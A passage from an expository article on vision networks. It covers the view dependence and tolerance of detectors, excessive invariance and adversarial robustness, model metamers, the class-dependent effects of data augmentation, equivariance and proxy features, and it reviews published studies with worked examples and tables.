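The fourth premise clearly holds for dogs. It fails for printed logos, which look much the same everywhere, so a template detects them well. The third premise is true only if the region shrinks along the directions in which the target varies. Like the elongated unit in the earlier example, a detector can become stricter only about wolves and lose no dogs. The first premise leaves "close" undefined, and the first objection below depends on that.

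A detector that checks only whether an object resembles a learned template will still classify most photographs correctly, so the problem is easy to overlook. If 2% of the dogs in a held-out test set are seen from above, a template matcher that misses all of them loses only two percentage points of its hit rate.

### Three ways to narrow a detector

A detector can get narrower because someone raises its threshold, because its tuning gets sharper, or because its training images covered a small range of appearances. The made-up scores below show why it matters which of these causes is responsible.

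| Detector | Cut-off | Dog, front | Dog, side | Dog, above | Wolf, front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Higher cut-off | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Sharper tuning | 5 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Narrow training | 5 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 | 4 |

The original detector accepts all three dogs and rejects the wolf. Raising the cut-off to 7 doesn't change the tuning, but the detector then rejects the dog seen from above. If the cut-off is lowered again, the detector accepts that dog.

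For the sharper detector, each score is the square of the original score, divided by 10. The dog from above again falls below the cut-off, but the order of the four pictures hasn't changed, and lowering the cut-off to 3 separates the dogs from the wolf. Sharpening does more harm if a later layer takes the scores as input, because the weaker responses may be too small to affect it. Both changes can remove false alarms but cause more misses, as with the bell-shaped units in the earlier example.

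After narrow training, the dog seen from above scores lower than the wolf. Any cut-off low enough to accept that dog also accepts the wolf, so the detector misses more dogs without becoming more specific. This case fits the argument best because the detector has no information about how the target looks from above.

Two studies show the effects of narrow training data. In *Revisiting Marr in Face* (2024), a network trained only on frontal faces learned representations with very little depth. Even its high layers contained too little to count as three-dimensional shape. Representing the side of a head would not help a network during such training. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) uses synthetic pictures with controlled changes in objects' position, size and colour. Whether the training pictures varied in the way the new task required affected performance very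 strongly, compared with the number of training pictures, the network's architecture or the choice of classes.

### Closeness in the network's own space

A critic could argue that calling a detector a template matcher is uninformative, since every unit matches a template in some space. The output unit for "dog" computes a dot product between its weights and the previous layer's activations, and it would do so even in a flawless dog detector.

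The critic is right that the detector matches a template, but what the template accepts depends on the activations it is compared with. If the earlier layers give similar activations to every view of a dog and different ones to wolves, a single template in that layer accepts all the dogs. If a dog seen from above produces activations more like those of a rug, the template misses it. An investigator can therefore test the criticism by checking which images produce similar activations in a layer.

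*ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2021) introduced a test with about 63,000 computer-drawn pictures of 200 objects, ten in each of 20 categories such as chairs and airplanes. The objects are grey on a black background, so colour and scenery don't help identify them. A program takes one view of an object, records the network's embedding (its activations in a late layer), and searches all the other pictures for the closest embedding. The match is correct if it shows the same object.

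Finding a correct match would be easy if the collection always held a nearly identical view of the same object, so the program removes the closest ones. The views of each object come in series, with 9 degrees of rotation between consecutive views. An "exclusion radius" of 2 removes every view of the same object within two steps, so a correct match must differ by at least 27 degrees of rotation. All views of other objects remain in the collection.

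Nam and colleagues ran the test on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. With 27 degrees of pitch (tipping the object forwards or backwards), the closest picture showed the wrong object 45% of the time. With pitch and yaw (turning it left or right) together, the error rate was nearly 60%. With pitch and roll (rotating it in the plane of the picture), the closest picture came from a different category 33% of the time. Shifting the object did almost no harm, because the embedding came from a layer that averages over positions.

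The background also mattered a great deal. When every candidate had a light background and the reference view had a dark one, the 33% rose to 42%. In a harder version, only the pictures of the correct object had the light background. The network then matched the reference view to an object from another category more than 70% of the time, even when the collection included the same view on the light background.

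The scoring is strict: if 99 of the 100 closest pictures show the right lamp but the single closest shows a boat, the answer counts as wrong. Nam and colleagues expect the error rate to approach 100% as a collection grows, so the 45% applies only to this set of 200 objects. It is still far better than guessing, which would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The grey objects on black also look unlike the photographs that ResNet50 trained on. Still, the comparison between shifts and rotations in depth holds for the same network and objects, and it shows that a template in this space would tolerate shifts but often fail on rotations in depth.

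### Storing more views

A detector can store as many templates as it needs. With enough stored views, every appearance of a dog is close to one of them. Pooling over several narrow units works this way and is sound as long as the views are available.

The number of templates grows quickly, though. One template for every 30 degrees of rotation around each of three axes comes to roughly 12 × 12 × 6 = 864 for a single object, before accounting for changes in lighting or movement of its parts. Each new object also needs its own set.

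Breuel (2003), in *Learning View Generalization Functions*, proposed a way around this. His system stores a few views of each object and separately learns how the views of objects in general relate to one another. To recognise a new view B, it picks the object ω with the highest value of

$$P(B \mid T_{\omega,1}, \dots, T_{\omega,r})\;P(\omega)$$

where the T's are the stored views of that object and P(ω) is how common the object is. Breuel calls the first factor the view generalisation function. It depends on what kinds of objects exist and how cameras form pictures of them, and it doesn't depend on which objects the system has stored. Learning a new object then requires only storing its views.

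He tried this on "paperclips", randomly bent wires that vision researchers use because their parts rarely hide one another. The system learned from views of 200 clips and then had to recognise new ones rotated by up to 40 degrees around two axes. He reports that comparatively few training examples are enough to learn a useful function. He adds that if the function needs updating for every new object, the method is no better than learning objects one at a time.

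Twenty years later Breuel returned to paperclips to find out what neural networks do. Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks with three possible mechanisms:

- Matching to the nearest stored view should work only for similar views, whichever way the object turns.
- Combining stored views in a weighted sum should work for all rotations around the axis seen in training.
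- Reconstructing the object in three dimensions should work for every view after only a few examples.

One study trained a ResNet-18 to tell up to 10,000 paperclips apart, using only rotations around one axis, and tested it on rotations around all three. With one or two evenly spaced training views, the network did about as well as nearest-view matching predicts. With three or more, it did much better on the angles between them. When trained on views at −15 and 15 degrees, the network recognised clips better at 0 degrees than at 30. Both angles are 15 degrees from the nearest training view, so a pure nearest-view matcher should do equally well at both.

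But the networks did poorly on views far outside the training range, and even worse on rotations around a new axis, so they weren't reconstructing the objects in three dimensions. The results were similar for chairs and for other architectures, including a vision transformer. Training on more clips made the networks better at recognizing each one from new angles, so they had learned something about views that applied to more than one object, which stored templates alone can't explain.

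### View dependence in people

Human vision also depends on viewpoint. Siddiqui and colleagues cite experiments in which people were slower and made more errors when an object appeared from an unfamiliar angle, and a long line of research holds that human vision stores particular views. Breuel chose his limit of 40 degrees partly because it seems to be about as far as people can generalise from a single view of a paperclip. View dependence alone shouldn't make a detector count as a template matcher, because human vision would then count as one too.

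Given this objection, a drop in accuracy at odd angles isn't enough on its own to support the charge, but people and networks still aren't equal. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) lists coping with changes in orientation among the strengths of human object recognition, and describes networks whose accuracy falls sharply at slightly unusual angles. Experience complicates the comparison, since people have usually seen ordinary objects from many sides. With paperclips, people are closer to the position of a network trained on few views.

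### Carrying tolerance over to other categories

A better test, which follows from Breuel's condition, is to train a network on dogs and cats in every pose but only on upright chairs, then show it an upside-down chair. If the network recognises the chair, the features that chairs share with the animals tolerate the change in pose. If it fails, it has learned upside-down dogs and cats as extra templates.

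In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (2020), Zaidi, Boix and colleagues ran this test with 12 ways of altering a picture, including blur, noise, colour changes and rotation. They altered the training pictures of some categories but not others, then measured accuracy on altered pictures from both groups of categories. They used ImageNet and FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 388 people.

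Accuracy on the second group rose as more categories appeared altered in training, by an amount that depended on the alteration. Tolerance to colour changes carried over after only a few altered categories, and tolerance to blur and similar filters carried over well. Tolerance to rotations of 90 or 180 degrees, which Zaidi and colleagues tested on faces, hardly carried over, with a gain of a few percentage points at most. They suggest this is because blur affects each small patch separately, whereas a rotation rearranges the whole object, so a network has to relate parts that are far apart.

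The results at the other extreme show that ordinary accuracy can be misleading. When only a few categories had altered pictures in training, the networks labelled new altered pictures of those categories almost perfectly, but they also tended to assign altered pictures of other categories to the same few. They had apparently learned that a blurred face must be one of the people blurred in training.

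To see what happened inside, Zaidi and colleagues compared each unit's response to a picture, f(x), with its response to the altered version, f(Tx):

$$h = 1 - \left|\frac{f(Tx) - f(x)}{f(Tx) + f(x)}\right|$$

If the responses are 10 and 6, h is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. The calculation excludes pictures that don't activate a unit, since a unit that doesn't respond either time would otherwise look perfectly tolerant. Average h rose with accuracy on the categories never altered in training, but not with accuracy on the categories seen altered, where networks could do well with little tolerance in their units.

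Carry-over is also weak in collections where some classes are much larger than others, as in many real ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, used handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 training examples in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They rotated every example by a random angle, or varied its background or the thickness of its strokes. Then they measured how far the network's class probabilities moved when a test picture changed in the same way, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

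$$D = \sum_j P_j \ln \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

P_j and Q_j are the probabilities of class j for the original and changed pictures. If a rotation moves the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, D is about 0.23. D would be 0 for a fully invariant network.

The divergence was larger for smaller classes under all three kinds of change. Showing the small classes more often helped somewhat, but it only repeats the same few pictures. In a control, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes only had a larger number of altered versions of them. The pattern was the same, so the cause is mostly the variety of appearances, not the number of characters.

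Zhou and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate changes in background or stroke thickness, then applied it to the small classes. This gave those classes much of the tolerance they lacked. They knew of nobody who had managed to train such a network on rotation.

### Cars from unseen angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, tested whether a network trained on one car seen from the front and another seen from the side can recognise the first car from the side. They arranged their pictures in a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint, held out one cell in every row and column, and trained on some or all of the rest.

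One collection has 15,000 realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models, each shown from five ranges of angle between front and side. Another has photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, with six categories and six viewpoints. In two more, handwritten digits vary in position or size. The number of training pictures stayed fixed within each collection (3,400 for the cars, 70,000 for the toys), so training on more combinations meant fewer pictures of each.

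Training on more combinations substantially improved accuracy on the held-out ones but slightly lowered it on the familiar ones. Narrow training therefore looks better on an ordinary test, which covers only familiar combinations. The improvement might have come from training on angles closer to the held-out ones. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the training angles closest to the held-out ones and added more distant angles, and accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose.

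Two separate networks, one identifying category and the other viewpoint, did far better on held-out combinations of the two than a single network that shared its layers between both tasks. On familiar combinations, the shared network was as good or slightly better. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the separate networks did better on the held-out combinations even with an eighth as many units.

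Madan and colleagues looked for the reason in the units of the last convolutional layer. For each unit they filled in the grid with its average activations, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and found the category with the highest average. Selectivity S compares that category's average with the average of the others, by the formula for class selectivity given earlier. Invariance I is 1 minus the difference between the unit's highest and lowest activation for its preferred category across the viewpoints. They combined the two as a geometric mean, the specialisation score:

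$$\Gamma = \sqrt{S \cdot I}$$

Suppose a unit's activations for its preferred car are 1, 0.9 and 0.8 from three angles, and its activations for the other cars average 0.1. Then S = 0.8, I = 0.8 and Γ = 0.8. A second unit's activations are 1, 0.1 and 0.1 for its preferred car from the same angles, and 0 for every other car. Then S = 1, I = 0.1 and Γ is about 0.32. The second unit is a template matcher for one car from one angle, but it would rank above the first by class selectivity alone.

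In the shared networks, about half of the units were selective for category and tolerant of viewpoint, and the rest were selective for viewpoint and tolerant of category. The scores rose with the number of combinations in training and were higher in the separate networks, and accuracy on the held-out combinations followed the same pattern. A network that must output the viewpoint can't discard that information, which may be why sharing layers lowers accuracy.

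These results are correlational, because nobody changed the units directly to see whether accuracy changed too. Tolerance to position came partly from the network's design. When Madan and colleagues removed the final pooling step, recognition of digits in unseen positions dropped to the baseline.

### Which orientations transfer

The held-out angles in the car pictures were never far from angles the network had seen for the same car. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) uses a harder task with 50 objects, which were airplanes, cars or asymmetric arrangements of blocks like those in a classic experiment on mental rotation. A network saw between 10 and 40 of the objects in every orientation and the others only in a narrow band of orientations, such as airplanes with their noses pointing down. It always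 saw 200,000 pictures in total.

Accuracy on the unseen orientations rose with the number of objects that the network had seen from everywhere. An average over all orientations would have hidden the most interesting part, which is that the gain was very uneven. Three kinds of new orientation worked:

- small rotations away from a familiar view
- rotations in the plane of the picture
- views with the same outline as a familiar one, such as an airplane from behind when the network knew it from the front

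In the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below the chance level of 2%, although the same networks were about 100% accurate on the kinds of view they had trained on.

Cooper and colleagues expressed these rules as formulas. The one for rotations in the picture plane is

$$E(\theta) = \max_{\theta_s} \left| c^{\top} e_{\theta,\theta_s} \right|$$

Here θ is the new orientation, θ_s is a familiar one, e is the axis of the rotation between them, and c is the camera's line of sight. Both e and c are unit vectors. E is 1 when the object rotates around the line of sight, like a picture turning on a wall. It is 0 when the object can reach the new view from the familiar ones only by rotating around an axis perpendicular to the line of sight, which reveals a different side of the object.

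A combination of the three rules matched the pattern of accuracy with a correlation above 0.8 in every condition. The combination's settings were fitted to those same accuracies, so the correlation measures how well the rules describe these results, not how well they predict new ones. As the number of fully seen objects grew, almost all of the improvement was on rotations in the picture plane.

The same trend appeared when the fully seen objects were airplanes and the others were block figures, so the effect carries over between kinds of object. A vision transformer behaved like the convolutional networks, as did a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Units that responded similarly to familiar and new orientations of the fully seen objects also did so for the other objects. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the two groups of objects share features, and that tolerance learned for a wing on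 one airplane also applies to a wing on another.

This seems to conflict with the finding that rotated faces hardly benefit from training on other rotated faces. But in training, the faces appeared either upright or at one fixed angle, whereas the fully seen airplanes appeared at every angle in between. The two results may also be closer than they sound, because Cooper and colleagues counted an orientation as successful even if accuracy was only slightly above chance.

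The criticism that detectors are template matchers holds for rotation in depth. In both the car and the paperclip experiments, a network could recognise an object from an unseen angle if it had seen that same object from several others. When all the known views of an object came from one narrow band, seeing 40 other objects from every side didn't help the network recognise it from outside that band. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-occlusion, where one part of an object hides another, and they note that people and monkeys can recognise objects beyond rotations in the picture plane.

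### Large pretrained models

The networks in these experiments were small, and most trained from scratch on a few dozen objects. Large models pretrained on very many pictures have seen far more variety, and they differ in how well they cope with a change of view. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares how well several of them mark out objects in new views, given reference views, without training specifically for the task. DINOv3, which learns from pictures without labels, did best, followed by its predecessors DINOv2 and DINO. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, generally came next, and three others, including SigLIP2, were much worse. The original DINO beat DINOv2 with several reference views, but DINOv2 did better with only one. A model can therefore be better than another at filling in between views but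 worse at going beyond them.

Some failures have nothing to do with tolerance. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examines nine pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, and separates two kinds of unstable view. In an accidental view, such as a painting seen from its edge, the picture is out of sight and no detector could recover it. The other kind is merely uncommon, such as a cushion seen from an unusual side, and only failures on this kind count against a detector.

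In *ShapeY*, Nam, Rios and Mel (2026) extended their matching test to 68,200 pictures, keeping the number of objects the same. According to an automated summary on the news site PulseAugur, a weaker source than the paper, they tested 321 pretrained networks, and even advanced ones struggled to match shapes consistently across changes of view and appearance.

None of these comparisons controls which views of each category were in the models' pretraining data. A model that recognises a teapot from below may have transferred its tolerance from other objects, or it may have trained on photographs of teapots from below. To tell which, researchers would need to train a large model on pictures that leave out chosen combinations of object and view, as Madan and colleagues left them out of a set of 3,400 pictures of cars.

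## Too much tolerance: when a detector stops seeing what matters

A program that reads handwritten digits has to recognize a slanted 6. But if its designer makes the answer the same for every rotation, the program can't tell a 6 from a 9, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. More training images don't help. If the two shapes match exactly and the two labels are equally common, the program does best by giving each label a probability of 0.5, and its loss on every 6 and 9 stays at ln 2, or about 0.69.

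A machine that counts plastic digits on a conveyor belt, whatever their value, needs this tolerance. So whether a tolerance is right depends on the target. It is wrong if the tolerated change can turn the target into something the detector should reject. The amount of change also matters, since the digit reader should accept a tilt of 15 degrees but not one of 180.

### Errors of sensitivity and errors of invariance

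Let D(x) be a classifier's answer for a picture x, and o(x) the correct answer, which researchers usually get by asking people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a change to the picture a nuisance if o stays the same and semantic if o changes. A classifier that was right about the original picture can then go wrong in two ways:

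| | D changes | D stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| o stays the same (nuisance change) | sensitivity error | correct |
| o changes (semantic change) | correct, if D changes to the new class | invariance error |

Most research on adversarial examples deals with sensitivity errors, but the same wrong answer can be a sensitivity error or an invariance error, depending on the original image. Suppose people see a dog in a picture and the classifier answers "wolf". This is a sensitivity error if someone made the picture by adding faint noise to a dog photograph that the classifier had labelled correctly. It is an invariance error if they made it by reshaping a wolf into a dog while the classifier kept answering "wolf". Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore count only small changes. Without a limit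 on size, any digit that a classifier misreads would count as an invariance error, because some unrelated digit could be taken as its starting point.

### Changing the picture while the scores stay fixed

Jacobsen and colleagues wanted to see what a classifier ignores. An ordinary network discards information, for example when a ReLU sets negative values to zero, so nobody can reconstruct the picture exactly from its output. They therefore built an invertible network, in which every step can also run backwards. It turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture contains. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest, which they call nuisance variables. The network mislabelled 29.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50 and 30.4% for ResNet-18, so it is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary classifiers.

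They then ran the network on two photographs, combined the class scores of the first with the nuisance variables of the second, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had the same 1,000 class scores as the first. They could pair almost any image content with any set of scores this way.

The paper's abstract describes this as altering a picture's class content without changing the hidden activations. That is slightly imprecise, because two different pictures can't have identical activations throughout an invertible network. Only the class scores, which determine the final decision, stayed fixed. Jacobsen and colleagues also tested an ordinary ResNet-152 to check that invertibility wasn't the cause. They adjusted pictures until their scores nearly matched those of another picture, and the network failed in the same way.

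They blame the usual classification loss, which is called cross-entropy. Write z_s for the scores, z_n for the nuisance variables and I for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. An invertible network loses nothing, so the information a picture holds about its label y splits into two parts:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

Training with cross-entropy increases the information that the network's scores hold about the label, but only until the scores suffice to label the training pictures. With ten equally common digits, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If one pixel in each training picture encodes the digit, scores based on that pixel alone already hold all 3.3 bits, and learning the strokes as well would not lower the loss.

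Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to read the label from the nuisance variables, while the network learns to make it fail:

$$\min_{\text{network}}\ \max_{\text{second classifier}}\ \big(-\log p(y \mid z_s) + \log q(y \mid z_n)\big)$$

Here p is the probability the network gives the right class, and q is the probability the second classifier gives it. If the second classifier does no better than guessing, the evidence about the class must be in the scores. After training with this loss, swapping the nuisance variables changed a digit's style but no longer its identity.

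A further test used digits with an extra clue, either a pixel whose position gave the answer or a background texture that went with each digit. All the networks had training errors below 1%. Jacobsen and colleagues then removed the pixel or shuffled the textures, with these error rates:

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
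| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The new loss helps a lot, which supports the diagnosis. But the network still misreads a third of the digits when one pixel is missing, and the method needs an invertible network. Later work also suggests that the original loss is only part of the cause, because networks trained without class labels have similar invariances.

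### Robustness bought with missed changes

Training on adversarial examples reduces sensitivity errors by teaching a network to give the same answer for every picture within some distance of a training picture. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this can create invariance errors, because distance in pixels matches differences in meaning badly. For each picture there is a smallest change that alters its class:

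$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : o(x+\Delta) \neq o(x)\}$$

Suppose that changing 25 pixels turns a particular 3 into a 5, while moving the 3 slightly to the left changes 60 pixels. A network that still classifies the image as a 3 after any change of up to 20 pixels may misclassify the shifted 3. A network that does so after any change of up to 60 pixels must label the 5 as a 3. No limit on the number of changed pixels rules out both errors.

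A better measure of distance would avoid these errors, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. A perfect measure would always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two of different classes, so a program could label any picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied over as few of the differences as it could. In a second set, the program could change every pixel, but only by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new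 digit. This happened for 55% of the digits with few changed pixels, and the successful changes altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average. With the 0.4 limit, it happened for 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the handmade ones.

On digits altered so that people gave them a new label, an undefended network also gave the new label 80% of the time when few pixels had changed and 51% of the time under the 0.4 limit. Binary-ABS, one of the most robust networks available, did so 47% and 8% of the time. Every defended network did worse than the undefended one, which itself missed about half of the changes under the 0.4 limit.

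One network came with a mathematical proof that it would give at least 87% of test digits their original label after any change within the 0.4 limit. The proof is valid, but it counts that label as correct even if people now read the digit differently. On the program's 100 digits, the network kept the original answer 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A network that never changed its answer would agree with people about as often, since people changed their answers on 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the handmade ones.

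Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often about the altered digits. Even a cautious limit of 0.2 made a network too tolerant. It gained little robustness to changes beyond that limit, yet it missed more changes of class at 0.3 and above than an undefended network did.

### Overly robust features

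It is puzzling that such networks still score well on ordinary tests. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a made-up task. A hidden class z is +1 or −1, and each input has a feature x₁ that always equals z/2 and a second feature x₂ that is either +1 or −1:

$$P(x_2 = z) = \frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$$

The correct answer is the sign of x₁. When k is 100, x₂ agrees with the class 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless. But people tidy the data they collect, for example by centring and straightening digits, and the model represents this by lowering k to just above 1. When k is 1.02, x₂ agrees with the class 99% of the time.

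Noise of up to 0.99 on each feature can't change the sign of x₂, which is 1 away from zero, but it easily changes the sign of x₁, which is only 0.5 away. A network that uses x₂ alone is therefore about 99% accurate on the tidy data even with this noise, but it ignores the only feature that defines the class. The paper calls x₂ an overly robust feature. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a plausible example. It is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST, and small changes to each pixel don't affect it much.

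Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during training, since randomising the features that shouldn't matter should make the network rely on x₁ again. The networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had made networks robust to large changes. They expected to see the same effect in photographs once networks could be made that robust on them. They point out that any dataset with small objects is at risk, because a change small enough for a robust network to ignore can cover the whole object.

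### Images that match for a network and not for people

Tramèr and colleagues chose in advance which changes to test, whereas Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used the network itself to find them. They recorded the network's activations for a photograph at one stage, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Every later stage then responds almost identically to the two images. They call the new image a model metamer, after the physically different lights that people see as the same colour. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than two random photographs' activations match each other, and if the network put it in the same class as the photograph.

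People sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so chance was about 6%. Their accuracy fell from stage to stage for all ten standard networks. For the first five that Feather and colleagues tested, it was near chance at the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which make a network rely more on shape.

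Adversarial training made the metamers clearly more recognisable, but training with random noise of the same strength did not. The late-stage metamers were still less recognisable than photographs in every network. The improvement from adversarial training fits the results of Stretch-and-Squeeze, where people recognised images from an adversarially trained network more often.

Adversarial training makes networks more like people in the metamer experiments but less like them on MNIST, partly because the changes tested differ in size. Feather and colleagues tested robustness to changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, about a 25th of the 0.4 limit on the digits, and a change that small seldom alters what a photograph shows. The experiments also measure different things. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether a network's final answer survives a limited change, while a metamer matches a photograph's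 activations across a whole layer and can differ from the photograph by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding by Engstrom and colleagues, consistent with the metamer results, that it is hard to find two pictures of different classes to which a robust network gives nearly the same scores.

Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two variants of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better. That variant blurs its activations slightly before downsampling them, so that fine detail doesn't turn into false patterns.

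Other networks also mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and they did better on the ones that people recognised. Much of the excess tolerance is therefore specific to each network and not needed to recognise objects. Adversarial training seems to remove some of it. People might also have their own peculiar invariances, but Feather and colleagues couldn't test this without access to the brain's responses at each stage. They doubt that such invariances are unavoidable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. *MAME* presents a way to search for metamers using feedback from human observers.

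A network can pass the metamer test and still be a poor detector. A network that copied its input, for example, would have perfectly recognisable metamers. The test can therefore reveal excess tolerance, but it can't show that a network has enough tolerance.

### Data augmentation and the classes it hurts

Data augmentation deliberately widens tolerance by altering each training picture at random, for example by mirroring it, while keeping the label the same. The most common version for photographs keeps only a random part of the picture and enlarges it. In the standard setting, that part can be as small as 8% of the picture's area.

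Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with increasingly strong cropping, 20 times at each strength. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm carried over when they reused the network on iNaturalist, a dataset of 10,000 species, where accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%.

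Their explanation is the 6 and the 9 in a more general form. If f* is the true labelling function and T_α alters a picture x with label y, the problem arises whenever

$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha \lVert y - f^*(T_\alpha(x)) \rVert^2 > 0$$

Some altered pictures keep their original label when they should have a different one, so a network that fits the training data perfectly must be wrong about them. How much alteration a picture can take depends on its class. Trained networks still recognised some classes from 8% of the picture, while others started to become unrecognisable once about half was gone.

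When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that suffer from it, those classes got worse just as before. They suggested that cropping the other classes biases the whole network, which also affects the uncropped classes.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Balestriero and colleagues found that the original figures overstated the harm. Many ImageNet photographs fit several labels, and "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes. When they accepted any label that people had judged correct for a photograph, the number of classes losing more than four points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. The 50 worst-hit classes lost one point on average instead of five. On this measure, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy for "barn spider".

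The remaining losses come from overlap between classes. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, and training the network to call that crop a car makes it start to label pictures from the "wheel" class as cars. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't help, because the crops of cars cause the error. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for the classes whose false alarms grew most under strong cropping, and cropped those less. The table gives average accuracy with the original labels.

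| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Down to 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Random cropping only for classes it helps | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes with growing false alarms | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The targeted policy recovers nearly half of the worst-hit classes' losses relative to mild cropping, with almost no loss for the other classes. The earlier fix failed because it was based only on misses, while the problem came from false alarms for a neighbouring class.

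*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) finds that blending training pictures, like cropping them, affects some classes differently from others. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that keeps augmentation from widening the gap between the best and worst classes.

### Keeping the information with equivariance

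Another approach is to give the network tolerance that later layers can undo. The group convolution, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, applies rotated copies of each template as well as shifted ones. Suppose a layer has a template for an upright 6 and copies turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The activations below are made up.

| Picture | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
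| 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

Turning the picture upside down moves the activations two places along the row and changes nothing else, so the layer is equivariant to quarter turns. The largest value is 9 for both pictures, so keeping only that value loses the difference between them. That suits the machine that counts plastic digits. The digit reader can instead use the whole row, where the 6 and the 9 are easy to tell apart, and still learn the shape only once. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 form a similar family, though that one developed through training.

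The extra copies require more computation, and the method works only for changes that a designer can write down as a rearrangement of the activations. It can handle rotation in the picture plane but not rotation in depth, because a photograph of the front of a car doesn't contain enough information to work out what its side looks like.

Equivariance also only postpones the choice of what to ignore, because a later layer still has to turn the activations into an answer. Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network kept every detail of the image, but its class scores did not depend on most of what people use to tell classes apart.

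## Proxy features: detectors tuned to the wrong thing

A detector that ignores most of what people use to recognise its target must depend on something else. Often this is a proxy, a feature that coincides with the target in the training images but not always elsewhere, like the kennels around the dogs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the example of a classifier meant to find pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. In its training data, every patient with a pneumothorax also has a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. If no other patient has one, a classifier that detects drains makes no mistakes on these X-rays. In a hospital, it would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

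A proxy detector can do well on a held-out test but badly on unfamiliar pictures because it responds to the wrong feature. A template matcher can show the same pattern of results because it accepts too few forms of the right feature. A single detector can have both faults.

| | Wide tolerance | Narrow tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Right feature | responds to dogs in any pose or light | responds only to dogs seen side-on |
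| Wrong feature | responds to any kennel, with or without a dog | responds only to one pattern of wire mesh |

Extra training photographs of dogs seen from above would help the detector that accepts only side-on dogs, but they would do little for the kennel detector if those photographs also showed kennels. More tolerance can make a proxy detector worse, because one that responds to every kennel will also respond to empty ones.

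### Formal definitions

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about choosing the best algorithm for a problem and not about vision, splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. It then compares training with later use:

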